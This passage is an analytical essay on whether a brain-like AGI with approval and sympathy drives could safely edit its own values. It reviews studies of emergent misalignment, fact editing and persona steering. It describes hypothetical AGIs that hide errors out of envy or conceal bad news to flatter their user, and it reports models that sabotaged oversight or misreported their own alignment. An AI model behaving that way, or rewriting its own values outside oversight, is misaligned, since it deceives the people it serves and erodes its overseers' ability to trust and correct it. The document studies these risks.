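Suppose Ana starts taking her hardest tax questions to a second AGI. Each time the second AGI does well, the first doesn't get the praise it expected. The missing reward makes the bracketed term in the learning formula negative, so the first AGI's score for the second's success gradually falls. The first AGI comes to like the thought of the second failing, and when it later notices an error in the second's work, it doesn't point it out.

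Then the AGI imagines what Ana would think if she knew about its envy. Its approval drive responds with a negative reward, which attaches to the envy because that is the thought active at the time. The AGI still wants the rival to fail, but it now dislikes having that desire.

Goal preservation doesn't settle whether the AGI would remove its envy. Removal is bad by the standard of the envy itself, since without it the AGI would have corrected the error and the rival would have looked good, but it is good by the standard of the AGI's shame. The AGI's value function has to score a thought that contains both, and the result may depend on which is more vivid at the time. Byrnes thinks that reflection lets people's endorsed desires work against their urges and can change their behaviour a great deal. He expects the same of an AGI with Approval Reward, and possibly larger changes, because it would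 have more ways to modify itself.

What the AGI could edit depends on where the envy came from. Byrnes describes an innate human drive that rewards the suffering of enemies, and he thinks developers should leave it out. If they had included it and it caused the envy, the AGI could delete that code. In the case just described, however, both the envy and the shame grew out of the wish for Ana's approval. If the AGI deleted the approval drive, it might in time lose both, along with its pride in being honest with her. It would not mind losing the envy, and opacity would make it hesitate only because it could not tell what else it would lose.

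A reader's comment on *6 reasons* describes something similar in a person. The commenter, who had been "pathologically selfless", chose a fictional character to replace the person whose approval they imagined. They report that they began to feel pride in acts that benefited themselves, and that the deaths of people they loved have hardly affected them since. They call the result a mess but do not consider the attempt a failure. One anonymous account is very weak evidence about how minds work, but it does describe someone who changed themselves to satisfy a second-order preference and lost something they had apparently not meant to give up.

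Shame can give an agent a motive to delete a want, because it makes the wanting itself bad, but conflict between two wants does not by itself create such a motive. An AGI without Approval Reward that wanted both X and Y could get more X if it stopped wanting Y. Byrnes tentatively expects it to keep both wants, and suggests modelling it as an agent whose utility grows with the logarithm of each. If its utility is log X + log Y and it has one unit of effort to divide, it does best by giving half to each. Cutting Y's share towards zero lowers its utility without limit, so it would not want a future self that ignored Y.

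### Whether it would be attached to its drives

An AGI might also remove a drive it wasn't ashamed of because it no longer had a use for it. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, a page on the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts this for curiosity. An AI that could calculate the value of a piece of information would not need curiosity, and might remove it if it had never become fond of it. Byrnes also thinks a mature AGI could do without curiosity. The page makes the same prediction about kindness. If developers gave an AI some small beginnings of human values, the AI might discard them when it reflected on itself.

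An AI will use its current preferences to choose its future ones, as people do. Evolution shaped people to spread their genes, but when they reflect on what they want, most would rather love a few children than spend all their time at sperm or egg donor clinics. Similarly, an AI with alien preferences would not correct them towards human ones just because it understood what its makers had intended.

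This is a good argument against expecting reflection to make an AI humane. It is a weaker argument that a brain-like AGI would discard its drives, because that depends heavily on whether the AGI has become fond of them. If Anyone Builds It itself describes how people become attached to things that began only as means to an end. For example, someone who has driven to the grocery store a hundred times just to buy food might miss the route after moving to another city. The book suggests that human brains often merge different kinds of value into one.

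A brain-like AGI would probably do something similar, because credit assignment does not separate means from ends. After years of reward from its curiosity drive, the AGI would score exploring, asking questions and resolving confusion highly. It might then protect these activities as things it valued, even if it regarded the drive behind them as obsolete.

To be attached to the drive itself, the AGI would also have to value being curious. Byrnes's *Notes* suggests how this could happen, using the example of Bob, who loves the taste of wine. Bob admires people who share his enthusiasm, and because his approval drive makes him want to resemble people he admires, he comes to take pride in being a wine connoisseur. Byrnes thinks a dislike of confusion could develop in the same way into lasting pride in one's honesty and insight, though he is unsure of some details of the mechanism. If he is right,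 an AGI with Approval Reward could become attached to some drives and ashamed of others, depending on its history. An AGI without Approval Reward would be more likely to treat a drive as a tool.

That history could depend on small events. According to the website, several people its authors know trace their outlook on life to a particular thought they had on a particular day when they were about six. If so, nobody could predict an AGI's attachments from its reward code alone, and the AGI might not discover them until it considered an edit that threatened one.

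### How much there is to lose

Opacity makes an AGI unsure which of its values an edit would change. How much that deters it depends on how much it wants each of them kept:

expected loss = p₁ × w₁ + p₂ × w₂ + …

Each p is the AGI's estimate of the chance that the edit destroys a given value, and each w is how much it wants to keep that value. Suppose it sets w at 10 for its concern for Ana's welfare, 1 for enjoying compliments, and −3 for its envy, which it would be glad to lose. If opacity leaves it with a 10 per cent chance of losing each, the expected loss is 1 + 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.8. If it did not care about keeping its concern for Ana, that w would be 0 and the same chances would give an expected loss of −0.2, so the side effects would count in the edit's favour. The formula oversimplifies a learned model by treating values as separate items, but it shows why two equally opaque AGIs could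 react to the same edit in opposite ways.

An agent can also be unsure what it ought to value. If Anyone Builds It notes that decision theory can handle this by letting an agent hold and revise beliefs about its own utility function. For example, someone who thought they loved orange juice might revise that belief after finding that they hate most brands. The 2018 review describes a design in which an AI treats its goal as something to learn from a human. When the human moves to switch it off, the AI takes this as evidence that being off is better, and under certain assumptions it lets them. Such an AI would fear a change to its current best guess much less than an AI that was sure of its goal would. But it would still have reason to avoid an edit that stopped it from learning from the human, since that would defeat its purpose.

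An AGI can be unable to read its values without doubting that they are right. It may not know what they are, but they still determine what it does, including which edits alarm it. Not knowing its values would make it unconcerned about losing them only if it also suspected that they were mistaken.

People commonly want their values to develop, and an AGI with human-like social drives might too. Byrnes observes that people usually describe such changes in themselves as growth, but may call the same change in someone else brainwashing. He also sees a dilemma for designers. If they fix an AGI's present values, they rule out moral growth and make the AGI brittle, but if they let its values change, they cannot tell what it will want later. In *Notes* he leans towards leaving most values free to change, as people's are, and relying on the AGI's foresight to preserve the ones it considers important.

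An AGI that wanted to grow would welcome some changes to its values and dread others, and the opacity of those values would make it hard to predict which kind an edit would bring. Its caution would then depend on how often it expected unplanned changes to be improvements. An AGI that saw most of its past changes as growth might expect the next one to be growth too, but it would be judging those changes by the values they had given it.

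### Whose values should judge the edit

The philosopher L. A. Paul examined a human version of this problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014). She asks the reader to imagine a chance to become a vampire. The reader's friends have all done it, and they say it is wonderful but no human could understand what it is like. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if a person can learn what it is like only by having it, and personally transformative if it changes what they care about most. Becoming a vampire would be both, and she argues that becoming a parent often is too. In such cases people can't choose in the ordinary way, by imagining each outcome and asking how much they would like it, because they don't know what the new life would be like and the person living it would have different preferences.

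An AGI considering whether to delete its wish for approval would face a similar choice. By its present values, a life in which it didn't care what Ana thought might seem cold, but after the edit it might feel relieved and see nothing missing. If it tried the edit on a copy and the copy said it was content, that report would be like the vampires' testimony, because the edit would have changed the standards by which the copy judged. Nobody knows whether an AGI would have experiences, so Paul's point about experience may not apply. Her point about changing preferences still does, because it requires only that the edit change what the AGI wants.

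Omohundro argues that an agent would judge a change to its values by the values it has now. The theorem gives this limited support, because Everitt and colleagues measure performance by the original utility function. The hedonistic agent, which judges by its future values, ends up playing chess badly, but they remark that the realistic agent's success by that measure is "nearly tautological". Their result shows that judging by present values serves present values, but it cannot show that an agent would be mistaken to give some weight to its future self's values.

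This objection doesn't apply to a designer who has given an AI the right goal, because the designer wants the AI to serve that original goal. An AGI deciding for itself whether to remain envious or dependent on praise has no such standard. Paul suggests that people should choose according to whether they want to discover who they would become. An AGI that valued such discovery might want to make an opaque edit partly because it could not foresee the result.

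## How an edit to a social drive spreads through learned values

Premise 2 is that the AGI cannot read its values, and premise 3 is that it therefore cannot predict what an edit would do to them. This doesn't necessarily follow, because reading and predicting are different abilities. Calling an AGI's values opaque could mean that it doesn't know what it values, where in its parameters a value is stored, or what a given edit will do. It could know some of these things without knowing the others.

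### What an agent can know about its own values

A father knows that he loves his daughter and could say in some detail what he would give up for her, but he couldn't point to the synapses involved. If a surgeon offered to remove his tendency to worry, he couldn't tell whether he would love her in the same way afterwards.

An AGI could get to know its values much as he did, by noticing what it chooses. It could also imagine Ana in various kinds of trouble and record the score its value function gave each thought, which would help it work out what it cares about without decoding any parameters. Premise 2 could therefore be true of the AGI's parameters even if the AGI had a fairly good idea of its values, at least for situations it could imagine.

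The AGI might also be wrong about its learned values. A participant in the discussion of *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover* describes an agent that thinks and acts as if solving a coding problem were its main goal, and later finds reasons to think its goal is something else. The example concerns language models, but people have a similar experience when they win a promotion and discover that they never wanted it.

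Finding where a value is stored is much harder. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes pictures everything a brain has learned as a vast list of unlabelled entries, such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184". Nothing in such an entry shows whether it concerns Ana.

Yet an agent can sometimes predict how its values would change without knowing where they are stored. Byrnes (2025) mentions in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* that he has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted. He doesn't need to know which synapses nicotine would alter, because millions of smokers have already become addicted. An AGI with a long record of similar edits could likewise predict the effects of the next one. The first AGI to delete a social drive would have no such record, so it would have to work out the consequences from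 its reward code and whatever it knew about how it learns.

### From a line of code to a value

The reward code looks like a good place to start editing because the AGI can read it, but a line of that code may take its inputs from parts that the AGI can't read. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes uses the example of a spider to explain why. The brainstem can detect a large spider in plain view, but no innate circuit can detect one that a person believes is behind the sofa. If only the sight of the spider felt bad, people could stop the feeling by closing their eyes. He proposes that a learned predictor, trained while spiders are visible, sets off the same reaction when someone just thinks of one.

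He thinks sympathy works the same way, which is why people can feel for a friend in another country. If an AGI followed this design, its code would show that a friend's pleasure brings a reward, but not which thoughts the learned predictor treats as a friend's pleasure.

Credit assignment then spreads the reward to whatever concepts are active at the time. Byrnes holds that the brain soon unlearns a desire that stops predicting reward. Deleting a line of the drive's code would therefore weaken every desire that depended on it, and the code doesn't list those desires. The set of these desires would also keep changing as the AGI's world model changed, because a reward can attach only to concepts the AGI has.

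The AGI's later choices matter too, because they determine which rewards it receives. Byrnes calls his avoidance of cigarettes "deliberate incomplete exploration", or staying away from experiences that would change what one wants. An AGI that had deleted a drive could likewise avoid situations that would teach it to stop caring about Ana. To predict the edit's effects, it would have to predict these choices, which it would make with values that the edit might already be changing.

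A discussion of *Social drives 2*, Byrnes's post on Approval Reward, shows how hard it is to trace a drive's effects even in people. A reader argues that the wish for approval can keep people enforcing social norms but can't have started the practice. Sympathy for victims might explain why people punish harmful behaviour, but they also punish harmless offences, such as dressing badly. The reader suggests that either the habit of punishing spread from harmful offences to harmless ones or a third motive was involved. The reply accepts this as good pushback and proposes a new two-step account, which starts with social dynamics that have non-social causes. An AGI trying to trace its own drives would have better records than people do, but much less experience of other minds like its own.

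### An invented example

In an invented example with simple numbers, an AGI has two separate lines of reward code. One gives it a reward of 2 when a friend is joyful, and the other gives it 2 when a rival has a setback. Watching other people takes time and attention, which subtracts 1.5 from the reward. Half of the episodes it watches show a friend's joy and half show a rival's setback, so watching has a net value of 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and the AGI's learned value function has come to assign it that value.

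The AGI is ashamed of enjoying setbacks, so it deletes that line. The true worth of watching is now:

½ × 2 + ½ × 0 − 1.5 = −0.5

The learned score takes time to catch up. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and, for simplicity, every update uses the average reward. Each update then moves the score a tenth of the remaining way towards −0.5, so after n updates it is:

V = −0.5 + 0.9ⁿ

The score is 0.40 after the first update, 0.31 after the second and 0.03 after the sixth. It first turns negative after the seventh, at −0.02. If the AGI watches people whenever the score is positive, it will watch them for the first six episodes just as it did before the edit. A test that ended there would make the edit appear to have worked.

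After the seventh, the AGI stops watching, so it no longer sees its friends' joy. The line that rewards their joy never runs, even though the AGI meant to keep that drive and left the line unchanged. Restoring the deleted line might not help, because an AGI that never watches anyone gets no new rewards to raise the score again.

The reward from real episodes would vary around the average. There is a one in eight chance that the first three would all be setbacks. The score would then fall to 0.30, 0.12 and −0.04, and the AGI would stop after the third. If the first three were all joyful, the score would still be 0.5. Two identical AGIs could therefore make the same edit and see its effects at quite different times.

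An AGI that looked only at the code would see two separate lines and might conclude that deleting one couldn't affect the other. Salib allows for something like this when he says an AI able to improve itself might lack other abilities needed to recognise the risk. A more careful AGI could log which line produced each reward, notice that half of its reward for watching came from setbacks, and do the calculation above before making the edit.

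Even that AGI would be assuming that its value function gives watching people a single score. If it had learned separate scores for watching friends and watching rivals, the edit would work as the AGI intended. The score for watching friends would stay at 0.5, the score for watching rivals would fall towards −1.5, and the AGI would soon watch only its friends. The log of past rewards would look the same in both cases. Checking how much it liked each kind of watching wouldn't help either, because before the edit both would score 0.5 in either case. Whether the AGI kept its sympathy would depend on how its learned model had grouped its experiences, and it can't read that grouping.

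The example also leaves out reasons the AGI might keep watching. Byrnes agrees that not paying attention is the simplest way for sympathy to fail, and notes that people often look away from suffering because it is unpleasant to see. He thinks they look at all partly because they want approval, partly because anxiety draws their attention against their will, and perhaps also because of other drives such as love. An AGI with similar drives might keep watching, or might care enough about Ana to notice its interest fading and make itself look.

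Its sympathy might also survive long disuse. In *Perils*, Byrnes argues that people stay compassionate towards absent friends because the brain updates its learned detector of other people only when someone is actually there. If the AGI worked the same way, its sympathy would be dormant, and an unexpected message from Ana might revive it.

A little evidence from people suggests that caring can outlast the rewards that produced it. USC Dornsife describes a study in *Psychological Science* in which people came to care more about someone whose joy they had learned to associate with a reward for themselves. The effect was subtle, but it continued after the rewards stopped. This fits the idea that learned values lag behind rewards, though a laboratory study doesn't show how long the lag would be in an AGI.

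### Whether the drives can be separated

Byrnes is fairly optimistic that developers could remove spite from human-like social drives and keep compassion. His theory traces both to what he calls the compassion/spite circuit. The reward it produces depends on whether it classes the other person as a friend or an enemy, and on whether that person is thinking about the one who has the drive:

| | Other person is thinking about something else | Other person is thinking about the AGI |
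|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy Reward: the friend's pleasure feels good | Approval Reward: being liked feels good |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: the enemy's suffering feels good | Provocation Reward: picking a fight feels good |

He thinks the parts responsible for compassion and for spite are separable, so developers could turn spite down to zero and perhaps turn compassion up beyond the human range. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he suggests they could do this by fixing the circuit permanently on "friend". He isn't worried that such an AGI would fail to stand up to bullies, since sympathy for the victims would give it a reason to.

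He expects side effects, although he thinks there may be ways around them. One comes from how the circuit detects feelings. On his account, people recognise what someone else feels by briefly simulating it with the machinery for their own emotions. An AGI without spite might simulate spite badly, and so might not notice that someone wished Ana harm. He suggests that AGIs may need a very small amount of spite, or may need it only during training, unless developers find another method that the brain doesn't use.

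Approval Reward would be harder to remove. Byrnes suspects that different groups of cells handle friends and enemies, but he thinks the same circuit produces both Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, in different situations. An AGI that copied this design would have no separate approval line to delete. It could weaken the whole circuit, but that would also weaken its sympathy. Or it could add a rule cancelling the reward whenever Ana was thinking about the AGI, but the rule would have to detect what Ana was thinking about, which would again depend on learned concepts. Byrnes also accepts that some other helpful and harmful drives may be impossible to separate.

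A reader's comment on *Social drives 1* questions whether people sort one another into friends and enemies so neatly. People can dislike a competitor and admire their courage, or feel compassion for an injured enemy soldier. Being outdone at something they care about can hurt more when the other person is close to them. If the reader is right, locking one setting on "friend" may not remove spite, and may change other attitudes that depend on the same setting. Byrnes says in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* that his specific examples are speculative and oversimplified at best.

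Fully separable circuits may still produce values that are not fully separable. The AGI in the invented example had two separate lines of code, but deleting one left the other unused because both had contributed to the same learned score. Byrnes's claim about circuits makes it more likely that an AGI could delete exactly the drive it wanted to, but it is much weaker evidence that only the values the AGI wanted to lose would change.

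The number of values that would change also depends on where those values came from. A commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* thinks that much of morality comes from culture and reasoning rather than from innate drives, and cites utilitarianism, whose very wide compassion would have seemed unnatural to almost everyone before the eighteenth century. If this is right, an AGI's principles might survive the loss of its sympathy drive. Byrnes would reply that some drive must have made those principles attractive to the AGI, but that drive need not have been the one the AGI deleted.

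### Editing the learned values directly

The AGI could leave its reward code alone and change the learned score for the thing it was ashamed of enjoying. It wouldn't have to wait for new experience to change the score, but it would have to find the right numbers to edit. In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (2023), Byrnes considers whether developers could find an AGI's concept of human flourishing and give it a very high score. Byrnes asks how they would know they had found that concept and not, say, the concept of a person saying the words "human flourishing". An AGI trying to lower its score for a rival's setback might similarly lower the score for pointing out a mistake, because the two had often occurred together.

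Even if the AGI found the right concept, it still wouldn't know what the edit would do. Byrnes imagines raising the score of someone's concept of the moon far above the scores of everything else they care about, including justice, friendship and eating. He expects their goals, plans and even their philosophy to shift towards the moon, but admits that he doesn't know exactly how. The editor knows what they changed and where, but can't predict the result, because the person will work out for themselves what caring about the moon involves.

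Ongoing learning might also undo the edit. Suppose the AGI sets its score for a rival's setback to 0 but leaves the reward of 2 in place. With a learning rate of 0.1, the next setback it sees raises the score to 0.2, and after seven setbacks the score is above 1, more than half its original value. For developers making such an edit, Byrnes suggests either switching off the learning of desires or changing it so that the new desire can't fade and no other can become as strong. A lasting direct edit may therefore require a further edit to the reward code or the learning rules, which would have its own side effects.

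When the AGI edits its reward code to delete a drive, it knows exactly what it has changed, but the effects appear gradually and in places it may not think to look. When it edits a learned score, it can check the immediate effect on its choices, but it may have changed the wrong thing. Deleting a drive is therefore easier to do correctly, though its consequences are probably harder to trace.

### Ambiguous rewards

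Deleting an AGI's sympathy drive could also make it matter much more what the AGI had learned to value when Ana smiled. Suppose two AGIs have the same reward code and history, but one came to value Ana's welfare and the other her smile. Both discover that she owes a large tax bill, and the second hides it from her to keep her cheerful. If its sympathy drive responds to what it believes about her, imagining how she will feel when she finds out triggers a penalty, which may over time teach it to care about more than her smile. Deleting the drive removes that penalty, so the second AGI could become a flatterer, while the first could still look after Ana.

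Neither AGI could tell from its past rewards which of the two it was. A third AGI might have come to want the reward signal itself, and it would see deleting almost any pleasant drive as a loss, whatever the drive was for. The idea of life without a social drive would also be very new to the value function, so an AGI's first reaction might be a poor guide to whether such a life would be bad by its own values.

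A drive that goes on correcting the AGI's values could also make them worse. In *Notes*, Byrnes describes a dilemma about whether an AGI should keep learning from the signals that train its values. If it does, its values will gradually come to fit the mistakes in those signals, especially once new technology creates situations they weren't designed for. If it stops, its understanding of the world will still change, and its old reactions will no longer mean what they once did. Deleting a drive prevents that drive's mistakes from further distorting the AGI's values, but also prevents the drive from correcting those values in new situations.

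### New ideas about the world

A drive can be useful long after it has produced a value, so an AGI could be wrong to think it can safely delete its sympathy drive once its concern for Ana is well established. Byrnes points out in *Perils* that concepts such as helpfulness are loose bundles of associations, and that in an unfamiliar case some of those associations may apply while others don't. For example, talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith might or might not be helpful. A person facing a hard case keeps thinking about it from different angles and noticing how each one feels, so their social drives help them decide.

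He is unsure what an AGI without such drives would do. It might form a preference more or less at random, dislike every option and do nothing, or become indifferent because it replaces its old concept with new ones that start with a neutral score. An AGI that deleted its sympathy drive could therefore still care about Ana in familiar situations but not know how to respond when something unfamiliar happened to her. Testing it on familiar cases would not reveal the problem.

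The unfamiliar thing could be an idea. Researchers call it an ontological crisis when an agent has to rebuild part of its world model on a new foundation, such as after losing religious faith. In *The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes imagines an AGI that has been scrupulously helpful for seven years, then reads a philosophy book, becomes convinced that everything has a mind, and no longer values human lives above rocks. If the AGI still had a working sympathy drive, the thought of a person in pain might still trigger a penalty that the thought of a rock did not, which could pull its values back. If it had deleted the drive years earlier, it would have to rely on whatever it had already learned.

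People disagree somewhat about how common severe crises are. Byrnes quotes the writer Wei Dai, who argued in 2012 that losing one's faith is at most a mild crisis, because a world without God still contains people and ordinary objects. Coming to see the world as only microscopic particles would be a far bigger change. Byrnes thinks that careful philosophical thought alone could cause a severe crisis, so the AGI couldn't rule one out by keeping its surroundings the same.

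These discoveries could change an AGI's values even if it never edited itself, so the AGI shouldn't attribute all of the uncertainty to the edit. It needs to predict how differently it would respond to them with and without the drive. Good records and a good understanding of its own learning might be enough to predict this for the next few weeks. To predict it for the next ten years, the AGI would also need to know what it was going to discover, which it couldn't learn from its present parameters even if it could read all of them.

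## What edits to neural networks and brains have changed by accident

Nobody can yet delete a social drive from a brain-like AGI and observe the effects, but people have altered other complicated systems without fully understanding them. Researchers have retrained language models on one narrow task, or changed a single fact or trait, and then checked what else changed. Doctors have treated patients with drugs and electrodes that act on the brain's reward system. If premises 2 and 3 are right, such changes should often have side effects that nobody foresaw. For each case, it matters whether anyone could have predicted the side effect, whether the changed model or person noticed it, and whether anyone could reverse it.

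### Narrow training with broad effects

In the best-known case, from early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, meaning they gave the finished model extra training that adjusted its parameters. The training data consisted of 6,000 requests for computer code, all with answers that contained security flaws. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that after this training, the model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves and suggested violence as a way to make quick money. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment.

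The first figures probably exaggerated how often the model misbehaved. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that it did so about 20 per cent of the time on eight questions the original team had picked afterwards for their interesting answers, but only 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance. They repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 models with publicly available parameters, comparing each model trained on insecure code with a twin trained on secure code. The models completed 240 neutral sentences. When the sentence was about what it would do after a betrayal, one model's secure twin would "end the friendship", while the insecure one would "track them down and confront them with a gun".

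The effect appeared again in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models showed it in both runs. Those two had more than 200 billion parameters, and larger models were generally more affected. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 models became misaligned. But medical advice is much closer than code to their test questions about safety and harm, so part of that result may be what the models were directly taught rather than a side effect.

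An experiment at OpenAI comes closer to editing reward code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained the reasoning model o3-mini by reinforcement learning, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers in a single field, such as health or car maintenance. In many of these fields, the model also became misaligned on unrelated questions. The reward was only a number, with no instruction to be malicious in general, so the wider change must have come from what the model had already learned. A more realistic mistake had a milder effect. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks did not become broadly misaligned, but they deceived people and sabotaged oversight more often.

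These results support premise 3, because someone who read only the altered reward would not have found the wider change. But they don't show that every narrow change spreads. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 harmful datasets, and for 12 of the datasets they also trained controls on the same questions with good answers. The controls showed almost no misalignment, though they might have changed in other ways, since the tests covered only eight kinds of misconduct. An AGI that deleted its craving for approval would not obviously be training itself on anything harmful.

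### Predicting the spread

According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Betley's team discovered the effect by accident. Li, Dai and colleagues, who wrote the paper, tested whether it could have been predicted. Before the harmful training, they recorded a model's internal activity (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) for the training examples and for 822 questions from ordinary users, then measured how far each question lay from the average training example. After the training, the questions that had been closest tended to draw the most harmful answers. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would mean that closer questions always drew more harmful answers.

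The method would be less accurate for a single answer, because Li and colleagues averaged questions in groups of up to 20. They also reported results from each model's best layer, though the pattern held across many layers. A bigger limitation is that someone has to think of a danger before the method can rank questions by it. Betley's team could have used it to decide where to look for malice, but only if they had already thought to look for malice. An AGI about to delete its approval drive would first have to guess which of its values to check.

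Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that activity recorded before fine-tuning could partly predict how well aligned the answers would be afterwards, though nobody had known to use it that way.

People can also avoid some side effects without predicting them in detail. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training and found that the models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, stopping early would have prevented it and kept at least 90 per cent of the skill. Stopping early never worked as well for the medical advice, where the skill and the misalignment developed together. An AGI could copy the method by turning down its reward for approval in small steps, and stopping if a trial copy began to change in other ways. At each step,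 it would have to wait for the copy's learned values to adjust to the new reward.

### What the changed models noticed

In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested language models for self-knowledge. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on insecure code or on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions, and then on correct versions of the same data. At each stage they measured how harmful the models' answers were and asked the models to rate themselves without showing them examples of their own behaviour.

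The trivia training raised the models' average harm score from 0.07 to 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models' ratings of their own misalignment also rose, from near zero to 0.62. The corrective training lowered the self-ratings to 0.14, but the harm score only to 0.43. The largest model had almost recovered, while the two smaller ones were still much more harmful than their self-ratings indicated.

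In another experiment, some models' descriptions of themselves did not reflect even the original damage. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned one model separately on six harmful datasets and asked each version which fitted it better, a description of an aligned AI or one of a misaligned AI. The versions trained on bad financial, medical and sports advice chose the misaligned description at least 96 per cent of the time. The versions trained on insecure code, bad security advice and bad legal advice chose the aligned description every time. Yet those three versions gave harmful answers to between 65 and 97 per cent of the questions when the researchers counted the worst of ten answers to each.

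The version trained on insecure code also usually failed to pick out its own very harmful answers. When shown one of its answers beside an invented alternative, it picked its own 97 per cent of the time if the answer was harmless, but only 14 per cent of the time if it was very harmful. An edited copy of the AGI that had changed in this way might sincerely report that it still cared about Ana when it no longer acted as if it did.

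Even a correct self-report may not come from self-knowledge. Weckauff and colleagues note that a model playing a malicious character could call itself misaligned because the character would say so. But neither experiment gave the models a record of their earlier behaviour. An AGI with good records of its past choices could compare them with its present ones and might notice a change that it could not detect by introspection.

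Tests of outward behaviour can miss changes too. Domingues and colleagues found that models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in how much deception, discrimination, flattery and other bad behaviour they showed. An AGI that gave its edited copy a single overall score could therefore miss the loss of a particular value. Looking inside the model sometimes helps. Wang and colleagues identified a pattern of activity in GPT-4o, which they called a "toxic persona", that became more active when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, while the model still scored zero on their tests for misalignment.

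### Changing the models back

Anyone who has saved a model's old parameters can restore them exactly, but repairing a changed model without that copy is harder. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the misaligned GPT-4o on 120 examples of secure code, which reduced the share of misaligned answers to 0.1 per cent. The same amount of good health advice reduced it to 0.5 per cent. But afterwards, the model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that the health advice had mainly suppressed the wider misalignment, without undoing the learned tendency to write insecure code.

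Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, saw a similarly quick recovery after about 40 examples of good financial advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and most of the rapid recovery disappeared when the researchers matched the lengths. The experiment covered only one model, but it shows that a repair can seem to work for reasons unrelated to values.

A repair can also leave the problem in place and make it harder to find. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an earlier result in which three methods of repair reduced misalignment, but it still reappeared in certain contexts, some of them harmless. In all these experiments, the people making the repair kept their original standard of good behaviour, whereas an AGI that edited itself in place might lose its own.

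### Editing one fact or one trait

Fine-tuning is a blunt way to change a model, which might explain its side effects, but researchers have also tried to change one fact at a time. RippleEdits, a test from 2023, contains 5,000 such edits, each with 10 to 15 follow-up questions. According to the survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), methods that altered the parameters directly were good at changing the chosen fact but averaged less than 50 per cent on the related facts that should have changed with it. For example, a model that had learned the name of a company's new owner might still give the old name when the question took an extra step of reasoning.

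The opposite fault is an edit that changes facts it should have left alone. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) predicts this damage by measuring how entangled facts are inside a model. Across 11,427 facts, its predictions had correlations with the observed damage that were on average 62 per cent higher than those of an earlier measure. Such damage is easy to miss because, as *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) explains, tests of fact editing typically check a list of related facts drawn up in advance. An AGI that directly lowered its score for a rival's failure might disturb other scores and still enjoy the rival's embarrassment.

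Personality traits are closer to values than facts are. One way to change them is with a persona vector, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as a difference between two averages. Researchers record a model's internal activity while it displays a trait and again while it does not, and subtract one average from the other. To strengthen the trait, they add a multiple of the result to the model's activity as it writes:

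h′ = h + α × v

Here h is the activity at one layer of the model, v is the persona vector, and α sets the strength. A negative α suppresses the trait. Adding the vector is called steering, and it leaves the parameters unchanged, so the effect ends when the researchers stop.

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three fairly small models along about 50 behaviours, one at a time, and used another model to score 67 behaviours in the answers. Between 33 and 50 per cent of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a side effect. The typical side effect was small, at 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4. Steering how much initiative one model took affected 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent affected only nine.

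This also means that the experiment detected no side effect in at least half of the pairs, which counts against a strong version of premise 3. Many of the side effects came from a single shift between terse and elaborate answers, which accounted for about 64 per cent of the variation. Roughly half of the side effects remained after the researchers allowed for this shift.

Ong and colleagues could partly predict the side effects from the model's ordinary activity, without steering it. When a side effect was large, their forecast of whether it would strengthen or weaken a behaviour was right 68 to 78 per cent of the time. Checking whether two behaviours had similar vectors worked much worse, partly because two behaviours could affect each other in opposite ways. Steering one model towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it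 less thorough. So even if an AGI found that weakening its envy had weakened its ambition, it could not assume that weakening its ambition would also weaken its envy.

Side effects can be improvements, but the harmful ones tend to be larger. *SteeringSafety* (2025) made 990 measurements of behaviours that the researchers had not meant to alter, and found 515 harmful changes, 343 beneficial changes and 132 cases of no change. When each change was weighted by the square of its size, the harmful ones made up 84 per cent of the total. One likely reason is that developers had already trained the models to do well on such measures, which left more room to get worse than to get better. An AGI judging an edit by its present values might be in a similar position, since it already pursues those values.

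Some edits have worked well. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) returned misaligned models to near their original rate of misconduct by steering a single internal feature. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that two combined traits disrupted each other only if steering could move both, while traits that came naturally to the model acted as anchors. If an AGI's values behaved similarly, its firmest ones might survive edits that disturbed the rest.

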